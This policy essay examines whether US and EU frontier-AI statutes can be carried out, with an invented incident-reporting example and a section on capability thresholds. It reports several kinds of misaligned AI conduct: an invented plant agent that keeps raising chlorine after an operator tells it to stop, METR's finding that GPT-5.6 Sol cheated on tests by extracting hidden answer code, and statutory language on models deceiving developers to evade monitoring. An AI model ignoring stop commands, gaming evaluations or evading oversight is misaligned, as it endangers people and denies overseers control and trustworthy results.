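# Testing whether AI statutes can be carried out by auditors, notified bodies and deployers before they are enacted

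## Who has to carry out an AI statute

An AI statute is a law that places duties on companies that build or use artificial intelligence. The European Union adopted a broad one, the AI Act, in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models. Governments do only a small part of the work that these laws require. Company engineers have to run tests, a committee of experts may have to decide what counts as a good test, an outside examiner may have to review the results, and an official has to read the submissions. If any of them cannot do their part when a duty takes effect, the duty will be in force but not carried out.

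### What implementability means

A statute is implementable if the bodies and firms it names can perform their duties by the date it sets, with the knowledge, staff, access and money they will have. An implementation gap opens when something a duty depends on (a technical standard, an auditor, an authority, a piece of information) does not exist on the day the duty starts to apply. Lawmakers often set this day, called the application date, well after the statute enters into force. The AI Act, for example, entered into force on 1 August 2024 with staggered application dates (Council of the EU, 2026).

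People who argue about AI bills easily confuse whether a rule can be carried out with other questions, such as whether it is desirable. California's SB 53, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, obliges every frontier developer to publish its web address and the release date of each new model. (In the American state laws, a frontier developer is a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations.) Every developer will manage that, but it won't make anyone much safer. A legislator may think an annual outside audit is the most valuable requirement in a bill and still doubt that anyone will be competent to sign the audit in time. The two questions are related, though. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive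 rules can track. That argument for preferring one kind of rule rests on a factual claim about what rule-writers can keep up with, which somebody could check.

Cost is more relevant, since an agency without money cannot do its job. The section of SB 53 that sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster takes effect only once the legislature has voted funds for it. Illinois charges its large frontier developers for the expense of running its law. But money cannot remove every obstacle. A company that builds a medical device on someone else's model cannot buy the records of how that model was trained if the developer refuses to share them. And an expensive duty may be feasible for a developer with half a billion dollars in revenue.

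Enforceability is whether the state can punish a breach. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, 2026), a large developer that fails to have its annual audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The state would have little trouble proving such a breach, because there would be no audit report. The Act makes no exception for a developer that looked for an auditor and found none, so this duty can be easy to enforce even when it is impossible to perform. Other duties are easy to perform but hard to enforce. For example, the same developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. It can easily write the summary, but the officials who receive it would struggle to find out what it omits.

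### One duty, from the statute to the user

Of the three state laws, SB 315 has the longest chain of parties who must carry it out, so it serves as the example here. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers (those whose annual gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year) must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

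The statute defines the harm to look for but provides no test for it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The statute does not specify which laboratory tasks a model must perform, or how well, before its help counts as "expert-level".

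The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the best practices on which the industry agrees. If a standards body has published a method for measuring a risk, such as how much a model helps a novice with dangerous biology, the developer can use that method and an outsider can repeat it. Otherwise, the developer has to devise its own method, and the outsider has to judge the method as well as the result.

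The developer sets the thresholds, runs the tests, decides on safeguards and publishes the framework. With each new or substantially modified model, it also publishes summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must give the auditor access to everything the auditor reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and copy nothing.

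An auditor is an outside party that examines whether a company meets a legal or stated requirement and signs a conclusion. In Illinois, the auditor must have demonstrated competence. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Compliance is judged largely against the developer's own framework, so a company that sets a lax threshold and keeps to it could, in principle, pass.

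The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can request access to the report, also with redactions. The Act gives no public official as wide a right of access as the auditor's, so the regulator's knowledge of what happens inside the company depends heavily on how well the auditor examined it.

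The last party is the deployer, a firm or public body that uses someone else's AI system in its own work. SB 315 places no duty on deployers. They receive what the developer publishes, including the model's intended uses and the general restrictions on those uses, but they may need more. A guide to the Act in the National Law Review (2026) advises business customers to negotiate for audit summaries, transparency reports and prompt notice of incidents when they sign contracts with model developers.

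Each participant in this sequence depends on work that someone else delivers first, so an early delay leaves less time for those who come later. Illinois nonetheless starts the framework and audit requirements on the same date. California's SB 53 reduces the problem in practice, because it has required companies of the same size to have a framework since January 2026. If a state passed the Illinois text without an earlier law like SB 53 in place, auditors would have to examine frameworks that companies had only just begun to follow.

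### The European model

The AI Act takes its procedures from product safety law. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Before a provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a system or markets it under its own name) can sell one, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. The first is to serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers biometric identification, education, employment, law enforcement and several other fields, unless the system's part in a decision is too slight to pose a significant risk. The second is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU product laws, provided that the product law already requires an assessment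 by an outside body.

The outside body is usually a notified body, a private or public organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessments. For nearly all the purposes listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including hiring and education, the provider checks its own system without involving a notified body.

Biometric systems are the exception. A provider that fully applies harmonised standards may choose between checking itself and going to a notified body. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the European Commission requests and cites in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission can also issue "common specifications" that have the same effect. If neither exists, or the provider applies them only in part, the notified body becomes compulsory. A late standard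 therefore leaves companies unsure how to comply and also sends them to notified bodies that have no agreed standard to test against either.

For AI inside regulated products, the assessment under the product law also covers the AI Act's requirements, so that manufacturers do not go through two procedures. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, doubt that this works well. Whether an AI component counts as high-risk depends on how dangerous the product is under the older product law, whose drafters were not thinking about how AI fails. In a paper accepted in March 2026, nineteen months after the Act entered into force, Jacobs and colleagues also reported that, to the best of their knowledge, no comprehensive overview yet existed of which products fall under the rule. A manufacturer that cannot look up whether a duty applies to it will struggle to carry out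 the Act even before testing begins.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, directly supervises providers of general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train. These providers don't need a notified body or a certificate before release. They must all document their models and, with some relief for open-source ones, pass information to companies that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

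Notified bodies become involved with frontier AI when somebody builds a frontier model into a regulated product. Suppose a manufacturer makes a diagnostic device around a model it licenses from a frontier developer, and medical device law requires a notified body for that class of device. The device is then a high-risk AI system, and the manufacturer is its provider. The notified body must check the device against the AI Act's requirements as well as the medical ones. Parts of the Act's Annex VII also apply, and these allow the notified body to see the training and test data where relevant and, once other means have failed, the trained model and its parameters.

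The manufacturer may hold none of these things. It may only send queries to the model over the internet. The Commission supervises the frontier developer but does not certify the device, and the notified body certifies the device but deals with the manufacturer. Whether the assessment can be done at all turns on what the developer has agreed to hand over. (Cars escape the difficulty for now: Jacobs and colleagues note that no conformity assessment against the AI Act's requirements currently applies to AI in vehicles.)

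### The American state model

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. Under this template, large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, but nobody has to approve a model before its release. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

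According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, the law trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Public bodies then verify what the companies claim. The companies already employ specialists, but verification falls to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the emergency management agency in Illinois. None of these began as an AI regulator. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

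The three laws set different deadlines for reporting a critical incident. California gives a developer 15 days from discovery. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE text, allows 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and Illinois does much the same. In all three states a developer has 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. The larger difference is Illinois's audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no analog in California or New York, where a developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk but need not hire anyone to examine its compliance.

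| Law | Who must comply | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers; deployers have lighter duties | The provider itself for most listed uses; a notified body for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside assessment; national authorities after sale | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | European Commission | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
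| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; Attorney General sues | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Annual outside auditor; emergency management agency; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

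The European high-risk dates are the ones the EU set in July 2026, when it postponed the original dates by 16 and 12 months, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Even a statute's start dates are easy to misread. In the Illinois Act, only the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028. Everything else, including incident and transparency reports, starts when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review guide gives January 2028 for those reports, so a developer that followed it would start reporting a year late.

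### When the text can still change

Implementability problems are easiest to fix during drafting, before a bill has sponsors with a stake in its wording. The next opportunity is in committee, where members can hear from the agencies and firms that the bill names and amend it. After that, the text can change and pass quickly. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced everything after the bill's opening formula. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state Senate adopted four floor amendments (changes made by the full chamber) before it passed the bill on 21 May 2026, and the legislature finished work on it eight days later. The California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) attributes the core of SB 53 to Assembly amendments of 5 September 2025. The governor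 signed the bill 24 days later.

Late amendments make it harder to test a bill in advance. An agency that studied SB 315 as introduced would have studied a text that nobody voted on, so a feasibility check has to be repeated, or at least updated, once the amendments are in. The Illinois statute still contains a small uncorrected error. It exempts whistleblower reports made "under Section 30" from public disclosure, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 deals with something else.

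In the EU, the late changes come in the trilogue, where Parliament and Council negotiate the final text with the Commission's help. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports, for instance, that in May 2026 negotiators replaced a delay tied to readiness with fixed dates.

American governors can also veto AI bills or negotiate changes to them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in 2024. New York's Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That comes close to an objection that the bill could not be carried out, since a company has to understand a duty to carry it out. The objection had an effect, as Hochul had agreed changes with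 lawmakers, and the legislature repealed and replaced the article it had passed in June 2025. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

After enactment, the remaining tools are regulations, which New York's new office may write, and periodic review. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to reconsider the law's main definitions every year, with a first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether companies can tell before they start training a model that the law will cover them, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. A committee could put both questions to witnesses before a vote. Congress could try this with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The bill would require independent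 audits and reports of critical incidents within 24 hours, under a single national standard.

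## Tracing a duty back from the person who must perform it

Political scientists have studied for half a century why public programmes stall after a legislature has approved them. Most of this implementation research covers programmes that had already run, but some of its methods also work on a bill. The simplest is to count how many parties have to agree before a programme can go ahead.

### Counting the agreements

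Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973; third edition 1984) describes a US Economic Development Administration project in Oakland, California. The agency wanted to create permanent jobs for minority workers by financing an aircraft hangar and a terminal, which a private company would use to expand and hire. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, the money was available, local actors seemed to favour the project and there was little open conflict. Several years later, almost nothing had happened.

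Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character" rather than anyone's wrongdoing. People had to reach a great many agreements and then keep them. Pressman and Wildavsky listed thirty points in the project at which someone had to make a decision, then counted the participants whose consent was needed at each point, for a total of seventy agreements.

Suppose a project needs n agreements, and each has the same probability p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is p^n. With seventy agreements and p = 0.95, the project's chance of getting through is 0.95^70, or about 2.8%. At p = 0.99, it is about 49.5%. For the project to have a 90% chance, each agreement would need a probability of about 0.9985.

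Many large programmes work, although these numbers imply that hardly any should. Elinor Bowen replied in the *Journal of Public Policy* in 1982 that the calculation leaves out what people do when they meet an obstacle. They ask again, bundle several decisions into one negotiation, and use early agreements to win over those still hesitating. They can also cut the parts of the programme that need the most consent. The table applies three of these tactics to the seventy Oakland agreements. The details, such as one retry and packages of ten, are invented to show the size of each effect.

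| How the seventy agreements work | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Each party decides once, independently | 2.8% | 49.5% |
| Each party that refuses gets asked once more, with the same odds | 84% | 99.3% |
| Negotiators make seven packages of ten, each as likely to pass as one agreement | 70% | 93% |
| After the first ten agreements, the other sixty parties each agree with probability 0.999 | 56% | 85% |

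The second row replaces p with 1 − (1 − p)^2, the chance of at least one yes in two attempts. At p = 0.95 that is 0.9975, and 0.9975^70 is about 0.84. So with one retry allowed at each step, a project that would almost certainly have failed will probably succeed.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, retested the original model and concluded that its "proof" depends on its assumptions and computations. He found no empirical basis for the probabilities and thought the model fitted only one special case of how programmes proceed. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on each other, which the original calculation rules out from the start.

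A committee should therefore keep the count and ignore the percentage. For each duty in a bill, it can ask who must agree before the duty can start, what happens if one of them refuses or is late, and whether there is time to ask again. The last question matters a lot for AI statutes because a fixed application date limits the number of attempts. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In those six months, the state's emergency management agency has to set up a channel for incident reports in consultation with the Attorney General. If the two offices take four months to discover that they disagree about the design, they will have little time to try again.

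Bowen's tactics also work better when people are reluctant than when they are unable to act. An official who refuses at first may agree later. But if a bill needs an auditor with skills that nobody has yet, asking again will not help, and the retry row in the table makes success look more likely than it is. The same is true if the authority that must make the series of decisions to designate a notified body has no staff. So the committee needs to know why each agreement might fail as well as how many there are.

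### What the text can settle and what it cannot

The Oakland study and others of its generation left readers with little hope that any programme could succeed. Daniel Mazmanian and Paul Sabatier started from those pessimistic findings and, around 1980, tried to state what would have to be true for a statute to work. They arrived at six conditions, which a committee can put to a bill as questions:

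- Are the objectives clear and consistent? If the agency can afford to do only half of what the bill asks, will its officials know which half matters more?
- Is the theory behind the bill sound? Performing the duties has to bring about the result, and the people bound by the bill have to control enough of the steps in between.
- Does the bill structure the work so that people are likely to comply? This covers the choice of agency, its money, the penalties and the number of parties who can block a decision.
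- Will the officials in charge be committed and skilled?
- Will organised groups, the legislature and the executive go on supporting the programme after it passes?
- Could a change in outside conditions undermine either the support or the theory?

Legislators can settle the first three in the bill's text. The other three depend largely on what happens after the vote, so a committee can only form a view about them, but it can ask for evidence, such as the agency's current job descriptions or a named official who expects to run the programme.

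SB 315's funding provisions are fairly sound. The fees it charges large frontier developers also cover any deficit from earlier years, so a low first estimate need not leave the programme short of money for long. The Act's theory of how its duties produce safety is weaker. The state is supposed to learn about dangerous events from developers' incident reports, but customers whom the Act does not bind may have much of the information a developer needs.

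Sabatier (1986), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research*, described the framework he had helped to build as top-down, an approach in which researchers start with a central decision and examine how far others carried it out. Critics thought this approach gave too much weight to the drafters and too little to the people lower down, who often have their own aims and shape how the programme works in practice.

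Richard Matland proposed in 1995 that each side was right about a different sort of policy. He sorted policies by how ambiguous their goals and means are and by how much conflict they cause. This gives four combinations, and a different factor decides the outcome in each.

| Ambiguity | Conflict | Matland's name | What mostly decides the outcome | What a committee should ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
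| Low | Low | Administrative implementation | Resources | Does the agency have the staff and the money? |
| Low | High | Political implementation | Power | Who will resist, and can the state make them comply? |
| High | Low | Experimental implementation | Local conditions and who takes part | Will anyone compare the results and revise the rule? |
| High | High | Symbolic implementation | The strength of local coalitions | Who will decide in practice what the words mean? |

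Hudson's *Symbolic implementation* quotes a 2016 article on Greek higher education that gives much the same account of the two high-conflict rows, in which the outcome is decided by political power where the rule is clear and by local coalitions where it is vague.

This grid works better for single duties than for whole statutes. SB 315, for example, arguably has a duty in every row. Large developers must file a statement with their names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the agency can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to file. That requirement is easy to understand, and few will fight it. The ban on contracts that stop safety staff from reporting dangers is just as clear, but a company with something to hide has a motive to resist it.

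The annual audit probably belongs under experimental implementation. According to the National Law Review guide, the Act had bipartisan support and the backing of both safety advocates and industry, but there is much less agreement on what a competent audit of a frontier developer involves. The first auditors will therefore partly invent it, and their results will differ. A committee that expects this would require someone to compare the first year's audits before treating them as equivalent. The duty to report a model that deceives its own developer may come closer to symbolic implementation. It applies only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer has to interpret those words even though the report would embarrass it.

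Matland's grid also suggests a risk in making a bill more precise. Vague wording often holds a majority together because each side can read it in its own way. A committee that makes the wording precise makes the bill easier to carry out, but it may also expose a hidden conflict and lose votes.

### Starting from the last act

These methods all begin with the statute. Richard Elmore (1979), in *Backward mapping*, proposed starting at the other end. According to *Epi. 247*, a teaching exercise from the University of California, San Francisco, forward mapping begins with the intent of the top decision-makers, lists the steps they expect from everyone below and defines a satisfactory outcome. Backward mapping begins with the people closest to the problem and describes what they actually do, including the private decisions that contribute to the problem.

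The analyst then works back up through the organisations involved. At each level, Elmore would ask how far this unit can affect the behaviour in question and what it would need to do so. The analyst writes the rule last, placing resources and duties where they will have the most effect. Analysts who map forward tend to assume that the people at the top control everything that matters. Starting at the bottom exposes this assumption early, because the first person the analyst describes may never have heard of the statute.

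For each duty, a committee first asks what last physical act the duty requires and who performs it. It then asks what that person sees, knows and wants at the time, what they need from the next person up the line, and whether the bill obliges anyone to supply it.

### A worked example: reporting an incident in Illinois

Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted form of SB 315, covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

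- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

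The 72-hour report goes to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The 24-hour notice of imminent death or serious injury goes to a law enforcement or public safety authority.

The following example is invented. A water company in Illinois runs its treatment plant with an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of actions on its own. A software firm built the agent on a frontier developer's model. One Friday night a plant operator sees the agent raising the chlorine dose. He tells it to stop, but it continues. He shuts the pump off by hand, but by then escaping gas has injured two of his colleagues.

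#### The operator and the water company

The operator calls an ambulance and then his supervisor. He saw a pump do the wrong thing, but he cannot tell whether the cause was a faulty sensor, a mistake in the software firm's code or the model itself, and he probably does not know whose model it is. The Act does not define "loss of control", so looking it up would not help him much. To contribute to a report, he would need a plain description of what to look out for, the name of the model and somewhere to send the information.

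His only option under the Act is to write to the state himself, through the agency's reporting channel, which must be open to the public. But the Illinois General Assembly requires officials to review developers' reports and provides only that they "may" review the public's. The developer is also not on the Act's list of bodies to which officials can pass incident reports. The state could therefore hold the operator's report while the company best placed to find the fault knows nothing about it.

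His employer can help more, because its engineers can preserve the records of what the agent did and rule out a broken pump. But the company also has reasons to wait, since two injured workers may sue, and a message saying that it lost control of its own plant would be useful evidence against it. The Act places no duty on the water company. The contract clauses that the National Law Review guide recommends would have vendors inform the customer, but here the customer has to inform the developer.

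#### The software firm and the developer

The software firm knows which version of the model the agent used and may hold the full record of the agent's instructions and actions. It is also the only party that has contracts with both the model's developer and the customer. The Act does not bind the firm either, unless it trains frontier models itself. It might prefer to correct its code and reassure the customer.

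Even if it does write to the developer, the message may arrive in the same queue as complaints about invoices. Somebody has to notice that the message describes an injury, compare it with the statutory definition and obtain records that the developer may not hold. The Act requires a developer releasing a new or substantially modified model to publish a way for people to contact the company, but does not require anyone to read the messages at weekends. Large developers must describe how they identify and respond to critical incidents, but only in the framework that becomes compulsory in January 2028, a year after incident reporting begins.

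The 72 hours start only when the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Carahsoft (2026), a technology supplier to public bodies, summarises the deadline as 72 hours from learning of the incident, which is easily mistaken for the actual rule. A support worker may learn on Monday that people were hurt, but an engineer may need until Wednesday to establish that the model was the likely cause. The Act does not settle whether the developer has "learned" something when an outside contractor reads it in the support queue.

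Suppose the water company tells the software firm on Tuesday, four days after the accident. The software firm investigates and writes to the developer the following Monday. The developer reaches a reasonable belief that Wednesday and uses its full 72 hours. Without anyone breaking the law, the state receives the report on Saturday, fifteen days after the gas escaped.

The 24-hour notice adds little at the plant itself, where the ambulance arrived long before the developer knew about the incident. The developer may be able to tell whether the same failure could happen at other plants. But the Act directs the urgent notice to a public authority, and nothing in its reporting section requires a warning to other customers.

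#### The state

The officials who receive the report need someone on duty who can understand it and decide whom to call. The Act requires them to review developers' reports but sets no time limit, so a report submitted by the deadline would lose most of its value if they were slow to read it. The reporting section gives them no power to have a model suspended, but they may pass the report to other state agencies or to the federal government.

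The penalties also have a gap. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so. A developer with $400 million in revenue is too small to be fined for not reporting.

#### What the statute would have to supply

Working back from the operator, a drafter would probably add the following:

- examples of what counts as a loss of control, in words that a plant operator could apply;
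- a contact point that the developer must staff at all hours and make known to its customers;
- a duty to pass on serious events, which reaches both the company that uses the model and any firm in between;
- a rule that those companies keep the relevant records for a set period;
- a rule about whose knowledge counts as the developer's;
- a requirement that the state forward credible public reports to the developer.

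The duty to pass on events would be the hardest to write. If the Act imposed it directly, thousands of businesses would come under a frontier AI law for the first time, and many would report every odd output to be safe. Elmore's question about who can most affect the behaviour suggests a less burdensome approach. Customers get access to the model on the developer's terms, so the statute could require the developer to include a prompt-notice clause in its contracts, and to make software firms include the same clause in contracts with their own customers. That would put the new legal duty on only a handful of companies. It would work less well for models that anyone can download and run, because the developer may have no continuing relationship with those users.

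The earlier arithmetic can be used to compare these fixes, though it is not a forecast. In the invented case, the information changes hands five times: from the operator to the supervisor, then to the software firm, the developer's support staff, the people who know the law, and finally the state. If each handover succeeds nine times in ten, the report gets through 59% of the time. If the operator also has an independent one-in-five chance of reporting directly to the state, the figure rises to about 67%. Removing two of the five handovers would instead raise it to 73%, without any direct report. A contact point that the plant can call directly, staffed by legally trained people, could achieve this.

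The result would differ for an incident inside the developer. If a model deceives the company's own monitoring, the first witness is probably an employee whose job is to watch for this. The Act protects that employee against retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The reporting chain is short, and the statute covers most of it. A committee should therefore map each kind of incident separately, because a reporting clause that works for an event in the laboratory can fail for one in a treatment plant.

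### Theories built from finished cases

Researchers built these methods by studying programmes whose outcomes they already knew, which limits their use before a vote. Early definitions of the field even excluded the period before enactment. Van Meter and Van Horn's *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), for example, holds that implementation begins only after legislation has passed and funds have been committed.

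Someone who knows that the Oakland project stalled will find plenty of agreements that could have stalled it, but they might find just as many in a successful programme. The early literature studied disappointing programmes more than successful ones, so it is hard to tell whether a missing condition causes failure or is also common in programmes that succeed. The illustration above has a similar flaw, since anyone can invent a case in which a chain breaks.

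Sabatier reported that his framework had undergone extensive empirical testing. That counts in its favour, but fitting a framework to completed or running programmes is easier than predicting what a new one will do. One question he associates with the top-down approach is how officials reformulated a policy over time on the basis of experience, which nobody can answer about a bill. *Ambiguity and conflict in policy implementation* likewise applies Matland's grid to a programme that was already operating, New Care Models in England's health service.

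Elmore came closer to what a committee needs by designing an implementation assessment for a single state bill, HB 371, in an appendix to *Implementation Issues* (Williams, 1981), a report for the US Department of Justice. The design shows that the method can be applied to a particular bill. Testing whether it predicts anything would require someone to write down beforehand which duties will fail and why, and then check. Some governments run official implementation tests before a vote, and these could supply such predictions if anyone later compared them with what happened.

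*Theory–Practice in Policy Implementation Research* (2004) argues that the field's findings are less consistently disappointing than many people think, and that researchers can do more to connect them with practice. Illinois offers a chance to make that connection. Its emergency management agency must send the General Assembly and the governor aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, with the first report due by 1 January 2029. Legislators there could record now how many incident reports they expect to come from customers and how long they expect those reports to take to arrive. To test these predictions properly, they would also need to know about incidents that nobody reported, which the agency cannot count.

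## Whether a requirement can be measured

A duty can fail even when everyone responsible is willing to perform it, if nobody knows how. Several proposals, for example, would require developers to watermark their models' output so that people can tell it from human work. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that experts dispute whether anyone can reliably do this, particularly for text. They call a proposal technically feasible if agreed engineering methods exist for carrying it out.

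A committee can look for this problem by taking a bill one requirement at a time and putting four questions to someone who would have to verify compliance:

- What would you observe?
- By what method, and how large is its error?
- Where does the pass mark lie?
- What access would you need?

A speed limit does well on all four criteria. A police officer measures a car's speed with a radar gun of known accuracy, compares it with the posted limit, and needs only a view of the road. Few duties in AI bills come close. Even generous access may not help if the records don't exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often regard documenting their data and testing as optional and too slow.

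### Three ways to word a duty

The table applies the questions to three wordings that a drafter might choose for a frontier developer.

| | "Complies with its own published framework" | "Poses no unreasonable risk" | "Scores below a set capability threshold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker observes | Records of what the company did | Nothing directly, since the harm lies in the future | The model's performance on set tasks |
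| Method and error | Document review, interviews and repeated tests; the main error is a missing record | No agreed method, so no known error | Repeated test runs; the checker can estimate the error |
| Pass mark | Whatever the company promised | The word "unreasonable" | A number |
| Access | Internal records and staff | Possibly everything, including how customers use the model | The model, ideally also without its safeguards |

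Under the first wording, an audit duty like the one in Illinois is only as measurable as the framework the company writes. If the framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, the auditor can compare the date on the test report with the release date. If it instead promises safeguards "proportionate to the risk", the auditor has to decide what is proportionate, which is nearly as hard as deciding what is unreasonable. A drafter could make the duty easier to measure by requiring the framework to state, for each threshold, the test, its known error and the score that triggers action.

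"Unreasonable risk" is hard to measure partly because it takes many trials to show that a disaster is unlikely. If a disaster has probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below p, n must be large enough to push that chance under 5%, which takes about 3/p trials. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a disaster. Nobody can run such trials when the disaster would kill more than 50 people, so experts have to argue from indirect evidence, such as what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Guha and colleagues note that machine-learning research has no agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk. Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk is reasonable, which depends on the benefits and is not a technical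 question.

A capability threshold looks much better, because an outsider can repeat the test and compare the result with a number. But the result can go out of date even if the developer doesn't train a new model, because users can raise a model's performance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrow set of examples), prompting it more cleverly or connecting it to other software. The measurement itself is a more serious weakness.

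### One model, three results

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its main measure is the "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

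Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result then depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
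|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a statute placed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule, although the interval extends well past 24 hours. It would be covered under either of the other rules, so the developer and the regulator could cite the same experiment to support opposite conclusions about whether the duties apply.

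How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the measurement. If the legislature wants to know whether a model can do an engineer's work, cheating should probably count as failure. If it is worried about models that get around their controls, breaking into a test's hidden files looks more like a success. Discarding the attempts also affects the result. It left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

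That case is extreme, and a rough measurement can still be useful. METR earlier estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, but it is still far below the imaginary statute's 24-hour threshold, so the statute would have worked. Thresholds become unreliable as models approach the limit of what the tests cover, and a law about frontier models is likely to set its threshold near that limit.

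A test can also be faulty without any cheating. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems, and found flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Such tests understate a model's ability, so if a high score triggers legal duties, those duties may not apply to a model they should cover. Scores can also be too high. Guha and colleagues mention that models trained on most of the web may already have been trained on the test questions. They also warn that a developer hoping to avoid a duty could adjust its model to fail the test while keeping the capability.

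A drafter who still wants a threshold should therefore also specify what the measurement is for, how to score cheating, and whether the estimate or the unfavourable end of its interval must meet the threshold. The text should let somebody replace a broken test without a new vote.

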